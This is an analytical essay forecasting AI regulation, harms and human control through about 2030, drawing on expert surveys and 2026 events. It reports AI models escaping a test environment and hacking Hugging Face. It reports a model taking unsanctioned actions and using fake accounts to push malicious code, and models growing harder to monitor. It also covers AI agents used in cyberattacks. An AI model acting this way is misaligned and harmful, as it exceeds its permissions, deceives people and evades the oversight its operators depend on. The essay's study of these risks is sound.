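Secrecy makes informal control easier to abuse. Conner warns that an administration could give one political party early access to a powerful model before an election, or hold back one company's model while approving a competitor's. He wants Congress to allow temporary restrictions, subject to public disclosure, court review and possibly a congressional override.

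### What Congress might pass

Eleven AI bills cleared committee in the summer of 2026, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). By early December, Congress had three proposals that were more ambitious. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced AI and let the government block dangerous models (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026, *The strongest AI bills yet*).

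| | SAFE AI Act | MONITOR Act | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sponsors | Two Democrats and one Republican in the House | A Democratic senator | A Democrat in the House |
| Who tests models | Government evaluators working inside companies | Independent organisations | Independent organisations |
| Main requirement | Models must meet government safety standards | Developers need approval before each release | No binding federal safety standards |

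The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, goes furthest. It would require tests before a company used a model internally, as well as before release. Developers would be liable for unintended actions their models took against third parties. The regulator could also limit how fast capabilities grow and require a set level of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues think these powers would let it ban fully automated AI research.

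Proposals earlier in 2026 would have limited state AI laws in return for federal rules. A bipartisan draft would have overridden those laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). A Senate draft from September would have overridden state laws, let the federal government block unsafe models and imposed a duty of care on developers, according to Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026). None of the three December proposals would override stronger state laws.

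Democrats won both houses in November 2026 and take control in January, which improves the bills' chances, but the bills will still need President Trump's signature or a two-thirds majority in each house to override his veto. The SAFE AI Act's emergency power to halt a model would take effect almost immediately, but most of its other measures would start 18 months after it became law. If the Act passed at the end of 2027, those measures would apply from mid-2029. If it had to wait for a new president and passed in the summer of 2029, they would start in early 2031, too late to affect AI in 2030.

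Forecasts of federal legislation are scarce and quickly go out of date. In December 2025, forecasters at the RAND Forecasting Initiative gave a 1% chance that a federal law regulating AI would pass before 1 January 2026. Only about three weeks remained, so the figure doesn't help predict the next four years. The chance of a law that lets the government block models by the end of 2030 is probably close to even, with two new Congresses and a presidential election before then.

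### Europe's powers and their limits

The EU already has a law of this kind. Developers of general-purpose models have had duties under its AI Act since August 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to enforce them on 2 August 2026. Gao (2026), in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, an article in the Chinese business newspaper Yicai, sets out the main powers:

- Article 91 lets the Commission demand documents and information.
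- Article 92 lets it evaluate a model and obtain the access it needs to do so.
- Article 93 lets it order a developer to correct problems or take a model off the market.
- Article 101 lets it fine developers.

The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission can also evaluate models before release, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models* (Stan, 2026).

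It has started with the mildest of these powers. The Commission's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). In November, according to Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, it asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more detail about recent safety incidents, including how many had happened, how they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed since. It also asked about reports that newer models are harder to monitor.

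Staffing limits how much the EU can check for itself. Its evaluation unit had 36 people on the eve of enforcement (Stan, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, 2026). In July 2026, OpenAI models broke out of a test environment and hacked the AI platform Hugging Face. Brando Benifei, one of the European Parliament's lead negotiators on the act, complained that the EU had learned of this from a company blog post. The signatories of an open letter summarised by Uuk warn that the act's strictest duties still rely on what companies declare about themselves. They want the EU to verify those claims, including how much computing power developers use.

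Other parts of the act have been delayed. Rules for high-risk systems, such as AI that screens job applicants, now start in December 2027, and those for AI inside regulated products start in August 2028. By March 2026, seven months after the deadline, only eight of the 27 member states had told the Commission which national authority would be their contact point. If the EU doesn't postpone the rules again, they should all apply by 2030, but enforcement will probably vary between countries.

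The act makes a European restriction more likely by 2030 because the Commission can now restrict a model without a new law. But it may rarely need to issue an order, because a developer that expects regulatory trouble can launch in the US first and delay its European release. Europeans would then get the model later because of the law, even though no official had blocked it.

### China's rules

China, which the LEAP question does not cover, already controls public releases of AI. Since August 2023, companies that offer generative AI services to the public have had to complete a security assessment and register their algorithms if the services could influence opinion or mobilise people. Since September 2025, companies have also had to label AI-generated content.

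These rules mainly govern the content that AI services give the Chinese public. They do not cover research or services offered only abroad, so they do little to stop a Chinese developer from publishing a model's weights for foreigners to download. But Chinese regulators could add tests for hacking ability or loss of human control to their existing checks much faster than a country without such checks could create them. China is therefore the country most likely to require state approval of public AI services in 2030, though it may not strictly control frontier capabilities.

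### Companies as political actors

Brandt and Segal report that nearly 70% of CFR's respondents expect frontier laboratories to gain more political leverage from AI than any other nonstate actor. The question did not compare laboratories with states, so the result does not show that respondents expect companies to overpower governments. Only 5% think domestic institutions are keeping pace with AI, and respondents' main concerns include regulatory capture, in which companies gain control over the agencies meant to regulate them. In a March 2026 survey of Americans, 74% said the government was not doing enough to regulate AI.

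AI laboratories have leverage partly because governments depend on them. Regulators need access to unreleased models and help from people who understand them, most of whom work for the developers. *The closing window for AI governance*, a 2025 analysis by the Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, adds that large technology companies have repeatedly threatened to withdraw their services from whole regions. That threat will be more powerful if hospitals and tax offices come to rely on one company's model.

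Even so, the events of 2026 show that AI laboratories with influence over policy are still subject to it. The US government cut off access to one leading laboratory's new models overnight and persuaded another to postpone its launch. It also used less drastic forms of pressure, such as the Defense Department's attempt to designate Anthropic a "supply chain risk".

A government has less reason to nationalise an AI company if it can already delay the company's releases, inspect its models and choose their first users. CFR's survey gives no probability for nationalisation, but nationalisation would become more plausible if a war began or a company openly defied an order. Without such a crisis, governments seem more likely to keep using a mixture of contracts, testing and export controls until 2030.

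### Could the laboratories set their own limits?

On 30 November 2026, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed that laboratories agree on how far AI may exceed human ability. The limits would rise over time, but developers would have to show that their safeguards were adequate before passing each one. The Next Web reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026) that the two would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control.

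Such an agreement needs a measure of ability that every laboratory accepts. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. For a text of *N* words, it is

perplexity = exp(−(1/*N*) Σ ln *pᵢ*)

where *pᵢ* is the probability the model gave to the *i*-th word before seeing it. In practice, models predict fragments of words as well as whole ones. If a model gives every correct word a probability of one in eight, its perplexity is 8, as if it were choosing between eight equally likely words. If it gives them one in four, its perplexity falls to 4. Better prediction means lower perplexity, so an agreement would set a floor that no laboratory could go below until it had proved its safeguards.

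Perplexity has some advantages as a measure. Researchers can calculate it on any text with little compute, and it changes smoothly as models improve, while a test of particular skills stops being useful once models score close to 100%.

Kaplan replied for Anthropic on 4 December. He published the company's perplexity figures and offered to collaborate, but argued that the measure misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. For example, a developer could train a model to predict the test texts badly but remain excellent at everything else. Kaplan also thought the limit would push laboratories towards more reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for succeeding at tasks. That can make a model much better at programming or hacking without improving its prediction of ordinary text, so a laboratory could obey the limit and still build a more dangerous system.

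Measuring several things at once, such as perplexity, performance on long tasks and the speed at which AI automates research, could meet part of the objection. Enforcement is a harder problem. Each laboratory would lose customers if it stopped at a limit while a competitor carried on, and developers outside the agreement could overtake those inside it. A national law could prevent the loss of customers to domestic competitors. The SAFE AI Act, for instance, would let the American regulator set "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities", but laboratories in other countries would still be free to continue.

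European specialists already had little faith in industry promises in 2024, when frontier AI was less dangerous than it is now. That year, Ojanen, Anttila and colleagues (2025), in *Governing rapid technological change*, asked a small panel whether EU policy should continue to rely on self-regulation through standards and codes of practice, and 80% disagreed. One respondent cited the UK, where developers had promised the government early access to their models for testing but did not provide it.

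### Why experts expect fragmented global rules

CFR's respondents agreed much more about international rules than about who will be able to build frontier AI. More than 80% scored the coherence of those rules in 2035 below 50 on a 100-point scale, where a low score means fragmentation, and 52% scored it below 30. The average score was 32 and the median was 29.

A score of 29 corresponds to a world with some common rules and much disagreement. In that world, the same model might face American security tests, a European safety assessment and Chinese registration. Respondents also expect governments and markets to adopt competing standards for safety, security, transparency and accountability.

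Governments could control AI tightly even if coherence is low. If the US, the EU and China each required approval for every frontier model under completely different rules, the coherence score would be close to 0, but developers would face more state control than they do now. The CFR result is therefore consistent with LEAP's 50% forecast of a national or European restriction, or even a higher forecast.

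Ojanen and colleagues had earlier found similar pessimism about international rules. In mid-2024, they surveyed 29 European policymakers, academics, think-tank staff and industry specialists in two rounds. In the first, the experts rated how likely and how desirable various developments were.

| Development | Likely or very likely | Unlikely or very unlikely |
|---|---|---|
| Robust global instruments through treaties or international bodies by the end of the decade | 28% | 37% |
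| Severe safety restrictions on larger and more capable models in the next few years | 9% | 46% |
| AI develops too fast for governments to keep up over the next ten years | 81% | 0% |

Most of the others chose the middle of the scale. About 86% thought strong global instruments were desirable, so the low forecast reflects doubt that governments can agree rather than opposition to an agreement.

Only 22 people answered the first round, so the 28% who thought global instruments were likely were about six people. The second round does not make these figures more reliable, because it asked different questions and only 12 of its 19 respondents had taken part in the first. The experts answered two years before the US suspended Anthropic's models and OpenAI delayed GPT-5.6. Their doubts about severe restrictions now look out of date, but little has happened since to disprove their doubts about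 treaties.

### A deal between Washington and Beijing

More of CFR's respondents chose a US–China agreement than any other route to a binding global agreement. Brandt and Segal link this to the two countries' technological and political strength. Nearly all the developers at or close to the frontier are American or Chinese, so a deal between the two governments would cover most of them. Respondents also expected the EU to be an important driver of global rules.

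The United States and China have agreed on something related to AI before. In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. That statement required neither side to give up much, whereas a limit on training frontier models would require both to give up a possible advantage and to trust that the other had done the same.

Checking compliance would be difficult. The Centre for Future Generations points out that satellites can find large data centres but cannot show what runs inside them. A data centre used to train a harmless language model looks the same from above as one used to train a military system.

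Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute propose an agreement designed around this distrust. A coalition led by the US and China would restrict the scale of AI training and dangerous AI research, with verification. People would keep access to current safe applications. The agreement is meant to prevent superintelligence until developers can build it safely. The proposal is not a forecast that governments will adopt it.

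The restriction on research matters because better algorithms would weaken a limit on computing power alone. Ho and colleagues estimate that the computing needed for a given ability falls sixfold a year. At that rate, a training run within a fixed limit could achieve after two years what would have taken 36 times as much computing at the start. Governments would have to keep lowering the limit or slow the research, which is much harder to detect than a data centre.

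The EU is also trying again for a global pact. According to a Financial Times report that Uuk summarises, officials hope President Trump's weaker position after the midterms and voters' anger at technology companies will make agreement easier. The EU is raising the subject in the G7, the G20 and the United Nations. Canada has proposed an international Technology Stability Board for AI. A body that shared test results and incident reports would be much easier to create by 2030 than one that could stop a training run in any major country.

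### What an accident would change

CFR asked how several events would affect the coherence of international rules.

| Event | Respondents' expected effect on global rules |
|---|---|
| Binding international treaty | More than 70% expect more coherence |
| Serious AI accident | More than 70% expect more coherence, 9% little effect |
| Large protests against AI | 44% expect more coherence, 35% little effect |
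| Conflict between the US and China | 53% expect more fragmentation |

The answer about a treaty is almost true by definition, since the scale measures binding common rules. The answer about an accident is more informative. The Centre for Future Generations likewise suggests that serious cooperation may become possible only after an incident bad enough to frighten political leaders.

So far, governments have responded to AI incidents faster on their own than together. After the Hugging Face hack and other cases in 2026, the Commission questioned the companies involved, the US task force told laboratories to report incidents, and members of Congress drafted tougher bills. No binding international agreement followed. A far worse accident might lead to one, especially if it harmed several countries and its cause was clear. But if governments suspected each other of causing it, they could become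 less willing to cooperate.

### The case for expecting more control

The best reason to expect more control than these surveys imply is that most of the answers came before the main events. LEAP's survey closed two days before the US acted against Anthropic, and CFR's closed four days after. Respondents had not seen OpenAI's delay of GPT-5.6, the six-company accord, the December bills or the first European requests for information. Some may have expected such steps, but the 50% forecast came from people who still thought a government might not intervene in a release until the 2030s. The administration had promised not to license AI, but it did so within weeks.

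Security gives governments a lasting reason to intervene, since officials will want to test each new model's hacking abilities before the public, or an enemy, can use them. This concern can arise under any party and in any country. In the US, it led a government opposed to regulation to act, and the next Congress is likely to be more favourable to AI rules. A serious accident, which could well happen by the early 2030s, would add to the pressure to intervene.

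The survey questions also concern fairly formal kinds of control. LEAP's question leaves out orders issued after release and may leave out requests. Strong national systems that differ from one another count for little on CFR's scale. Governments could therefore gain a great deal of practical influence over AI even if both forecasts prove correct.

There are several reasons to be cautious about predicting tight government control of AI. The US lifted its controls on Anthropic after 18 days, the EU has already delayed part of its AI Act, and Congress may produce bills for years without passing one. Open-weight models also limit what any single country can achieve. Companies may persuade governments to accept weaker rules, particularly if their models become important to the economy and the armed forces.

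Considering the evidence on both sides, the chance that the US, UK or EU will formally restrict an initial release by the end of 2030 now seems closer to 70% than to 50%. The chance of at least one more informal delay, such as the one OpenAI accepted, is higher. The events of 2026 are a much weaker reason to raise forecasts of a binding treaty. Limited agreements on testing or incident reports are plausible by 2030, but common rules enforced in all major countries would probably require both a US–China deal and a shock large enough to force one.

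## How likely is serious harm from AI by the early 2030s?

The median expert on the LEAP panel gives a 62% chance that, by the end of 2050, AI will cause an event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion in damage. Superforecasters give 70% and the public 35%. The Forecasting Research Institute collected these forecasts in May and June 2026, in the survey that also covered model releases.

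If such an event happens, both experts and superforecasters see a 25% chance that it will come by 2031 and a 50% chance by 2035. The experts' figures therefore imply an overall chance of 15.5% by 2031 (0.62 × 0.25 = 0.155) and 31% by 2035. The superforecasters' figures imply 17.5% and 35%.

These results are approximate, because multiplying two medians does not always give the median of the forecasters' own products. Take three invented forecasters:

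| Forecaster | Event by 2050 | If it happens, chance it comes by 2031 | Own forecast for 2031 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 10% | 9% |
| B | 60% | 25% | 15% |
| C | 20% | 50% | 10% |

The medians of the first two columns are 60% and 25%, which multiply to 15%, but the median of the last column is 10%. The real error could be smaller or larger, depending on whether people who think an event is likely also expect it soon.

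### What would count as a serious event?

An event that meets LEAP's threshold by 2031 is more likely to do so through deaths than through financial damage. One airliner crash can kill more than 50 people, but damage of $100 billion is rare. A 2025 cyberattack on the carmaker Jaguar Land Rover slowed the whole British economy, yet it cost the company only about £196 million directly (Constantin, 2026, *NCSC annual review*). It would take nearly 400 attacks of that size to reach $100 billion.

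Panellists most often expected the event to come from errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure, or from cyberattacks. Military systems came next, followed by transport accidents and people deliberately using AI as a weapon. In several of these cases, it could be hard to decide whether AI was the cause. If an officer approves an air strike on a target that AI helped to select and 60 civilians die, people will disagree about whether to blame the software or the officer.

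The forecast can depend heavily on how serious harm is defined. As of late 2024, 37 users of the forecasting site Metaculus gave a 25% chance that an AI malfunction would cause 1,000 deaths or $200 billion in damage before 2032 (*Before 2032, will we see an event precipitated by AI malfunction*). The site's forecast was 80% for a lower threshold of 100 deaths or $1 billion, according to *Probability of AI caused disaster*, a post on LessWrong. Both questions exclude disasters that people cause on purpose or through negligence.

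The Metaculus forecast of 25% is higher than the 15% implied by LEAP's experts, even though the Metaculus question requires a larger event and excludes misuse. Definitions can't explain that difference, so the two groups must disagree. LEAP's figure is more recent and comes from a larger panel, but the Metaculus forecast is a reason to suspect that 15% is too low rather than too high.

### How much will cybercrime cost?

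Cybercrime is easier to track than most harms from AI, because the FBI publishes the losses that victims report each year. Reported losses doubled from $10.3 billion in 2022 to nearly $21 billion in 2025. LEAP's experts forecast how losses will grow if AI progress to 2030 is slow or rapid. The last row of the table shows losses if they kept growing as fast as they did between 2022 and 2025.

| Reported US losses | 2026 | 2028 | 2031 | Average yearly growth from 2025 |
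|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median forecast, slow AI progress | $25 billion | $35 billion | $46 billion | 14% |
| Median forecast, rapid AI progress | $31 billion | $50 billion | $70 billion | 22% |
| Recent growth continues | $27 billion | $43 billion | $87 billion | 27% |

Experts expect losses in 2031 to be about 52% higher with rapid progress than with slow progress. Even with rapid progress, their median forecast has losses growing more slowly than they have recently. They see a one-in-four chance that losses in that scenario reach $93 billion or more, slightly above the recent trend. The median forecasts are hardly alarmist, though the trend covers only three years and fast growth rarely lasts.

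The panel's two forecasts of losses in 2026 differ by $6 billion. This is odd because the year was nearly half over when the panel answered, so AI progress between then and 2030 could do little to change that year's losses. Panellists may have reasoned that a world heading for rapid progress would already have more capable AI in 2026, or they may have exaggerated the difference between the scenarios.

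Reported losses are also only part of the damage, and the FBI can count only what victims report. British government research estimates that malicious cyber activity costs UK organisations £14.7 billion a year in total, or about $20 billion. That is nearly as much as the FBI's total for the US, which has a far larger economy.

### The attacks of autumn 2026

Attackers began using AI agents much more widely a few months after the LEAP survey closed. In early November, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) warned of an unprecedented rise in incidents, but it had not yet seen exploitation increase in line with the number of software flaws found with AI's help (Martin, 2026, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*). Three weeks later, it reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked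 rise’ in AI-driven attacks*).

The attackers use software that security professionals developed to test their clients' defences. They combine it with a cheap open-weight model, or with access to a closed model from an illegal reseller. An agent then searches a target's systems for weaknesses, learns from each failed attempt and keeps going at little cost. In minutes, it can find a forgotten password or an unprotected connection that a human attacker might have missed for years. One such tool, Artex, was reportedly used in an October attack on the European Commission.

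American agencies describe a similar change. On 5 December, the FBI said AI-enabled campaigns had been targeting critical infrastructure worldwide since at least October (Skinner 2026, *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government*). The US cybersecurity agency CISA said it had responded to "numerous" attacks involving automated AI tools.

These warnings make the forecast for slow progress look too low, but they do not include the figures needed to test it. None of the agencies has published a count of AI-assisted attacks or an estimate of what they cost. The NCSC's annual figures, which include 1,831 reports of attacks and 80 incidents of national significance, stop at the end of August. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) had already noted in February that systematic data on AI-assisted crime was scarce.

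The attacks also differ from what LEAP's panellists mainly expected. Many thought deception would drive losses, through methods such as deepfakes (realistic fake audio or video) and personalised messages. Agents that break into computers add a second source of losses without making fraud less common.

The FBI's total for 2026 will be the first real check on the forecasts. If it is above $31 billion, losses would already be ahead of the forecast for rapid progress. But the new attacks began late in the year, so the 2027 total will show their effect better.

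The NCSC's own forecast is that criminals are "highly likely" to use AI-powered malware in a ransomware attack on Britain's critical infrastructure by 2028. British intelligence agencies normally use that phrase for a probability of about 80 to 90%. In a ransomware attack, criminals lock a victim's data or systems and demand payment. The forecast doesn't cover how much harm the attack will do, so one that closed a water company's billing office for a day would count, even though the harm would be far below LEAP's threshold.

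### Could AI kill a tenth of humanity?

LEAP's experts consider an AI catastrophe on this scale, with more than 800 million deaths, far less likely than a serious event.

| By the end of | Median expert, slow AI progress | Median expert, rapid AI progress | Ratio | Difference in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% | 12.5 | 0.92 |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% | 5 | 4 |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% | 5 | 8 |

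The Forecasting Research Institute summarises this as a roughly fivefold increase in risk from rapid progress, which is correct for 2050 and 2100. For 2030, however, rapid progress makes the risk about twelve times as high. This is probably because the scenarios specify AI's capabilities only until 2030. In the slow scenario, AI is still an assistant in 2030 and could hardly cause a catastrophe on this scale. By 2050, it could have caught up with AI in the rapid scenario, so the two scenarios differ less.

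The 2030 ratio is also sensitive to tiny changes in the medians. If the median for slow progress had been 0.1% instead of 0.08%, the ratio would have been 10. People have little experience telling such small probabilities apart.

The 1% for 2030 is conditional on rapid progress, so quoting it without that condition would overstate the experts' concern. Suppose there is a 25% chance of rapid progress, and that the risk in all other cases is the same as with slow progress. The overall chance of a catastrophe by 2030 is then 0.25 × 1% + 0.75 × 0.08% = 0.31%, or about 1 in 320. The true figure would be somewhat higher because moderate progress is probably riskier than slow progress. The 0.31% estimate is within the range of 0.01 to 0.35% that Saeri and colleagues quote from earlier forecasting tournaments.

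Experts also forecast catastrophes from any cause, such as nuclear war. If AI progress is rapid, they give a 15% chance of one by 2100, and the median expert attributes about two-thirds of the risk to AI, compared with about 30% if progress is slow. Panellists who attributed a large share to AI argued that it is becoming involved in every route to catastrophe. For instance, it might help to design the pathogen that causes a pandemic or choose the targets in a war. Others thought the older dangers would remain substantial without AI.

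### Will AI weaken democracy?

Harm to democracy may be impossible to measure in deaths or dollars. LEAP's panel forecast how many of the world's ten largest economies the Economist Intelligence Unit, a research company, will classify as authoritarian in 2040. It now classifies two of them, China and Russia, that way. Without assuming any particular level of AI progress, the median expert and the median superforecaster both expect the number to stay about the same.

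If AI progress by 2030 is rapid, the median expert gives a roughly 25% chance that at least four countries on the list will be authoritarian, and a 5% chance that at least five will be. Reaching four would mean two of the eight democracies on the list (the US, Germany, Japan, the UK, India, France, Italy and Canada) becoming authoritarian. Panellists who expected more authoritarian countries argued that AI would improve surveillance, censorship and repression.

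These forecasts are for 2040 and don't imply a figure for the early 2030s. They also leave out lesser damage, because the index has a "hybrid" category between democracies and authoritarian states. A country could lose fair elections or independent courts and be classed as hybrid, which would not add to the count of authoritarian states.

### Why are the Delphi study's figures so much higher?

The experts in the Delphi study were far more pessimistic. Under business as usual, they gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of catastrophic harm by late 2030. The table shows the five risks they considered most severe, along with misalignment.

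| Risk | Chance of catastrophic harm, business as usual | With pragmatic safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous AI capabilities, such as deception or weapons design | 21.5% | 12% |
| Cyberattacks and weapons that people develop or use with AI | 21.0% | 12% |
| Concentration of power and wealth | 18.0% | 11% |
| Competition that leads developers or states to neglect safety | 16.6% | 7% |
| False or misleading information | 12.8% | 5–10% |
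| Misaligned AI | About 17% | 9% |

These percentages can't be added together because the risks overlap. An AI system that helped a terrorist make a biological weapon would fit the first two rows. Peter Slattery, one of the study's designers, told MIT Sloan that competition between developers is "an instrumental risk that creates other risks". Because they did not ask about the joint probability, Saeri and colleagues warn against concluding that the chance of at least one catastrophe in five years is 85%, as it would be if the 18 risks were independent and each had a 10% chance. But that chance can't be lower than the chance of the most likely catastrophe, so the panel's answers imply that it is at least 21.5%.

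The Delphi study's estimate is higher than the 15% that LEAP's experts give for 2031. This is surprising because the Delphi study's threshold for deaths is a million, while LEAP's is 50, and a larger disaster should be less likely.

The two studies measure different things. LEAP counts an event based on cost only if it does at least $100 billion in damage. In the Delphi study, experts judged the severity of harm over the whole five years, and some may have added up many small losses. LEAP's forecast for slow progress implies that Americans will report about $170 billion in cybercrime losses between 2026 and 2030. If AI caused 60% of those losses, the damage in this one country would be more than $100 billion, even if no single event reached LEAP's threshold.

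The Delphi scale is ambiguous about catastrophic financial loss, which it describes as "economic collapse" but starts at $100 billion, only about 0.3% of annual US economic output. One expert may have pictured a collapse and another a run of costly frauds. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that experts may have focused on different kinds of harm, whose thresholds may not be equally severe.

The answer format could also have raised the figures. Experts divided 100 points among five levels of harm, so someone who had no idea and split them evenly would have given 20 points to catastrophe. LEAP's panellists gave a single probability for one event, which does not encourage such a split.

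Estimates also depend on how answers are averaged. The Delphi figures are means, which a few very worried experts can raise, while LEAP reports medians. In October 2024, six members of the forecasting group Samotsvety (2024) put the chance of an AI disaster at 1, 2, 10, 16, 35 and 40%. One of them took this to mean a million deaths within ten years. The mean of the six answers is about 17% and the median is 13%, while the group's own method, which gives less weight to high answers, produced 9.7%.

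The choice of experts probably makes an even larger difference. In the Delphi study, anyone could volunteer through a public form, and participants rated only the risks they knew about. Between 34 and 163 people rated each risk. Someone who has chosen to work on AI-designed weapons is likely to worry about them more than most. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes an extreme case, in which concerned specialists gave a 20% chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 and sceptics, mostly superforecasters, gave 0.12%.

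Saeri and colleagues note that specialists often give extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than superforecasters do. LEAP's results suggest that this is not true of smaller disasters, since its superforecasters gave an event with 50 deaths a higher probability than its experts did. Superforecasters therefore seem to doubt mainly the largest disasters, rather than being complacent about AI in general.

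Both studies could be right if most of the harm is financial and builds up gradually, but their forecasts of deaths are hard to reconcile. If AI killed a million people by 2030, at least one event would almost certainly have killed 50, so the chance of a million deaths should be lower than the 15% LEAP gives for such an event. Harm to democracy does not explain the gap well either. On the Delphi scale, a political catastrophe means global democratic collapse or permanent authoritarian rule. LEAP's experts give only a 5% chance that three of the eight large democracies will become authoritarian by 2040, even with rapid progress.

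LEAP's figures are a better guide to the risk of mass deaths than the Delphi study's, because LEAP's question is clearer and people with good forecasting records also answered it. LEAP's forecasts and the higher one from Metaculus are consistent with a chance of roughly 15 to 25% that an event as large as the one in LEAP's question will happen by the end of 2031. The chance of a million deaths by 2030 must be much lower, probably a few per cent at most. The Delphi study is more useful for comparing risks and for showing which ones specialists think safeguards would reduce.

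### Could defences keep harm below these levels?

Safeguards might reduce the risks considerably. When the Delphi experts assumed pragmatic, affordable measures, they lowered their estimates of the chance of catastrophe by about 40 to 60% for most of the leading risks. They still gave each of the 24 risks at least a 5% chance of causing catastrophe, and five, including environmental harm and inequality, stayed above 10%. But the study described the safeguards in only one sentence, so the experts may have imagined different measures, from a voluntary code to a strict law.

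In a 2025 study summarised in *Forecasting biosecurity risks from LLMs*, experts forecast that the risk from biological weapons would fall almost to the level they expected without AI if companies selling synthetic DNA had to screen their orders and AI models had safeguards against misuse. Screening works because a plan for a virus is useless to someone who can't obtain the material to make it. In 2025, several AI companies added safeguards to new models because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons.

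However, AI had already reached some dangerous capabilities that the experts in the biosecurity study had expected in 2030 at the earliest. Even effective defences could come too late if they take years to set up.

In cybersecurity, the NCSC says good practice would prevent nearly everything it has seen from AI agents. The agents use known weaknesses, and their constant probing makes them easy to detect. Defenders can also use AI. In Project DROMOS, a British government trial, AI found hundreds of potential security problems in official networks, some of them critical. The NCSC expects defenders to keep a structural advantage because they own the systems and can monitor and change them.

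That advantage helps only organisations that use it. Companies have left known flaws unrepaired for years because upgrades cost money, and agents now find those flaws faster than many companies fix them. One of the NCSC's technology chiefs expects AI to favour attackers in the short term, because automated defences are not yet reliable enough. The NCSC said in a December post, *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026), that progress in frontier models had changed the risk for every organisation.

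The people who could prevent harm are often not those who would suffer it. The Delphi experts rated users and the public as the most vulnerable to nearly all the risks, and developers and governments as the most responsible for reducing them. A developer that delays a model to make it safer bears all the losses from the delay, while most of the benefit goes to other people. Liability and insurance could correct this by making developers pay for more of the harm.

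Some LEAP panellists expected smaller disasters to lead governments to impose safeguards before AI could kill a tenth of humanity. This would help explain why experts think a serious event is more likely than not by 2050 but give a global catastrophe only a 1 to 5% chance by then. Governments responded to the incidents of 2026 within weeks, though they mostly acted separately.

Warnings of this kind come from the first serious event, so they can only help prevent later ones. They work best when harm grows in steps and its cause is clear, as with repeated attacks on hospitals or power grids. An engineered virus might come without such a warning, because its first outbreak could already be a pandemic. DNA screening would therefore have to be in place before that outbreak.

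## Will AI stay under human control, and will it be judged safe?

Screening DNA orders limits what people can do with AI, but it does little to stop a system that acts against its operators' wishes. By 2030, AI systems may do what people intend without anyone being able to show that they do. Even if someone can show it, the public may still distrust them. Millions of people could also trust and rely on agents that nobody has tested properly.

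### Will AI systems do what people intend?

Leading models in 2026 sometimes act in ways their developers did not intend. The UK's AI Security Institute asked Anthropic's Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network, with internet access on and the usual cyber safeguards off. In nine of 43 runs, the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that the model also used fake accounts to press a real software developer to approve malicious code.

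Nine in 43 is about 21%, but that rate is weak evidence about ordinary use, because most customers get a model with safeguards and few ask it to break into anything.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes this incident and three earlier ones to poor operational security and two alignment problems: motivated reasoning and a willingness to take harmful actions in pursuit of a narrow task. A model trained to finish its assignments can do damage by finishing them regardless of the consequences, even if it has no secret plan against humanity.

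In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor expect people and organisations to stay in charge of AI, and supervising it to become a growing part of human work. Their optimism doesn't depend on developers making every model perfectly aligned, because organisations can also limit what a system has permission to do, monitor it, audit it and build in fail-safes, as they do with other dangerous technology.

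This argument works only if organisations apply the limits. In the three earlier incidents, Claude models reached real computer systems because someone had misconfigured a test environment run by an outside company. If AI safety specialists make such mistakes, hospitals and small firms will too.

Nisan Stiennon, a former member of OpenAI's technical staff, argued in January 2026 that current methods of aligning AI do not fully work, and that developers will probably not have fixed them by the time AI is much more powerful. The physicist Anthony Aguirre goes further in his essay Keep The Future Human, predicting that on the present course people will "lose (or cede) control" to AI. He blames both the technology and the conditions in which companies are developing it.

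The Delphi study's forecast of about 17% for misaligned AI covers only catastrophic harm. It doesn't measure how often the experts expect AI to disobey, since an agent could ignore instructions every day without causing a catastrophe.

AI will probably be more dependable on ordinary tasks in 2030 than it is now, since customers won't keep paying for agents that ignore their instructions. Commercial pressure does much less to prevent failures that are rare or that customers don't notice. For example, if an agent wrongly reports having checked a set of accounts, its user may be satisfied until the tax office finds an error.

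### Losing influence through delegation

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that people could lose control of AI even if every system did what it was told. Governments and companies serve people partly because they need workers, taxpayers, soldiers and customers. If AI does most of the work, those institutions will need people less, and people will have less influence over them. This could happen gradually, as each firm or ministry delegates a little more to AI because its competitors do, without any single step looking like a loss of control.

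One objection is that people can have influence without working. Pensioners vote, own property and sue, and governments take them seriously. Legal rights could protect everyone else too. But those rights depend on courts and officials to enforce them, and a government that didn't need its citizens' labour or taxes would have less reason to respect their rights. Voting and property rights probably make a collapse of human influence by 2030 unlikely, but they offer less protection over several decades.

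The historian Yuval Noah Harari fears that in five, ten or twenty years "all humans will just have no idea what is happening anymore", because finance, politics and science will have become too complicated to follow.

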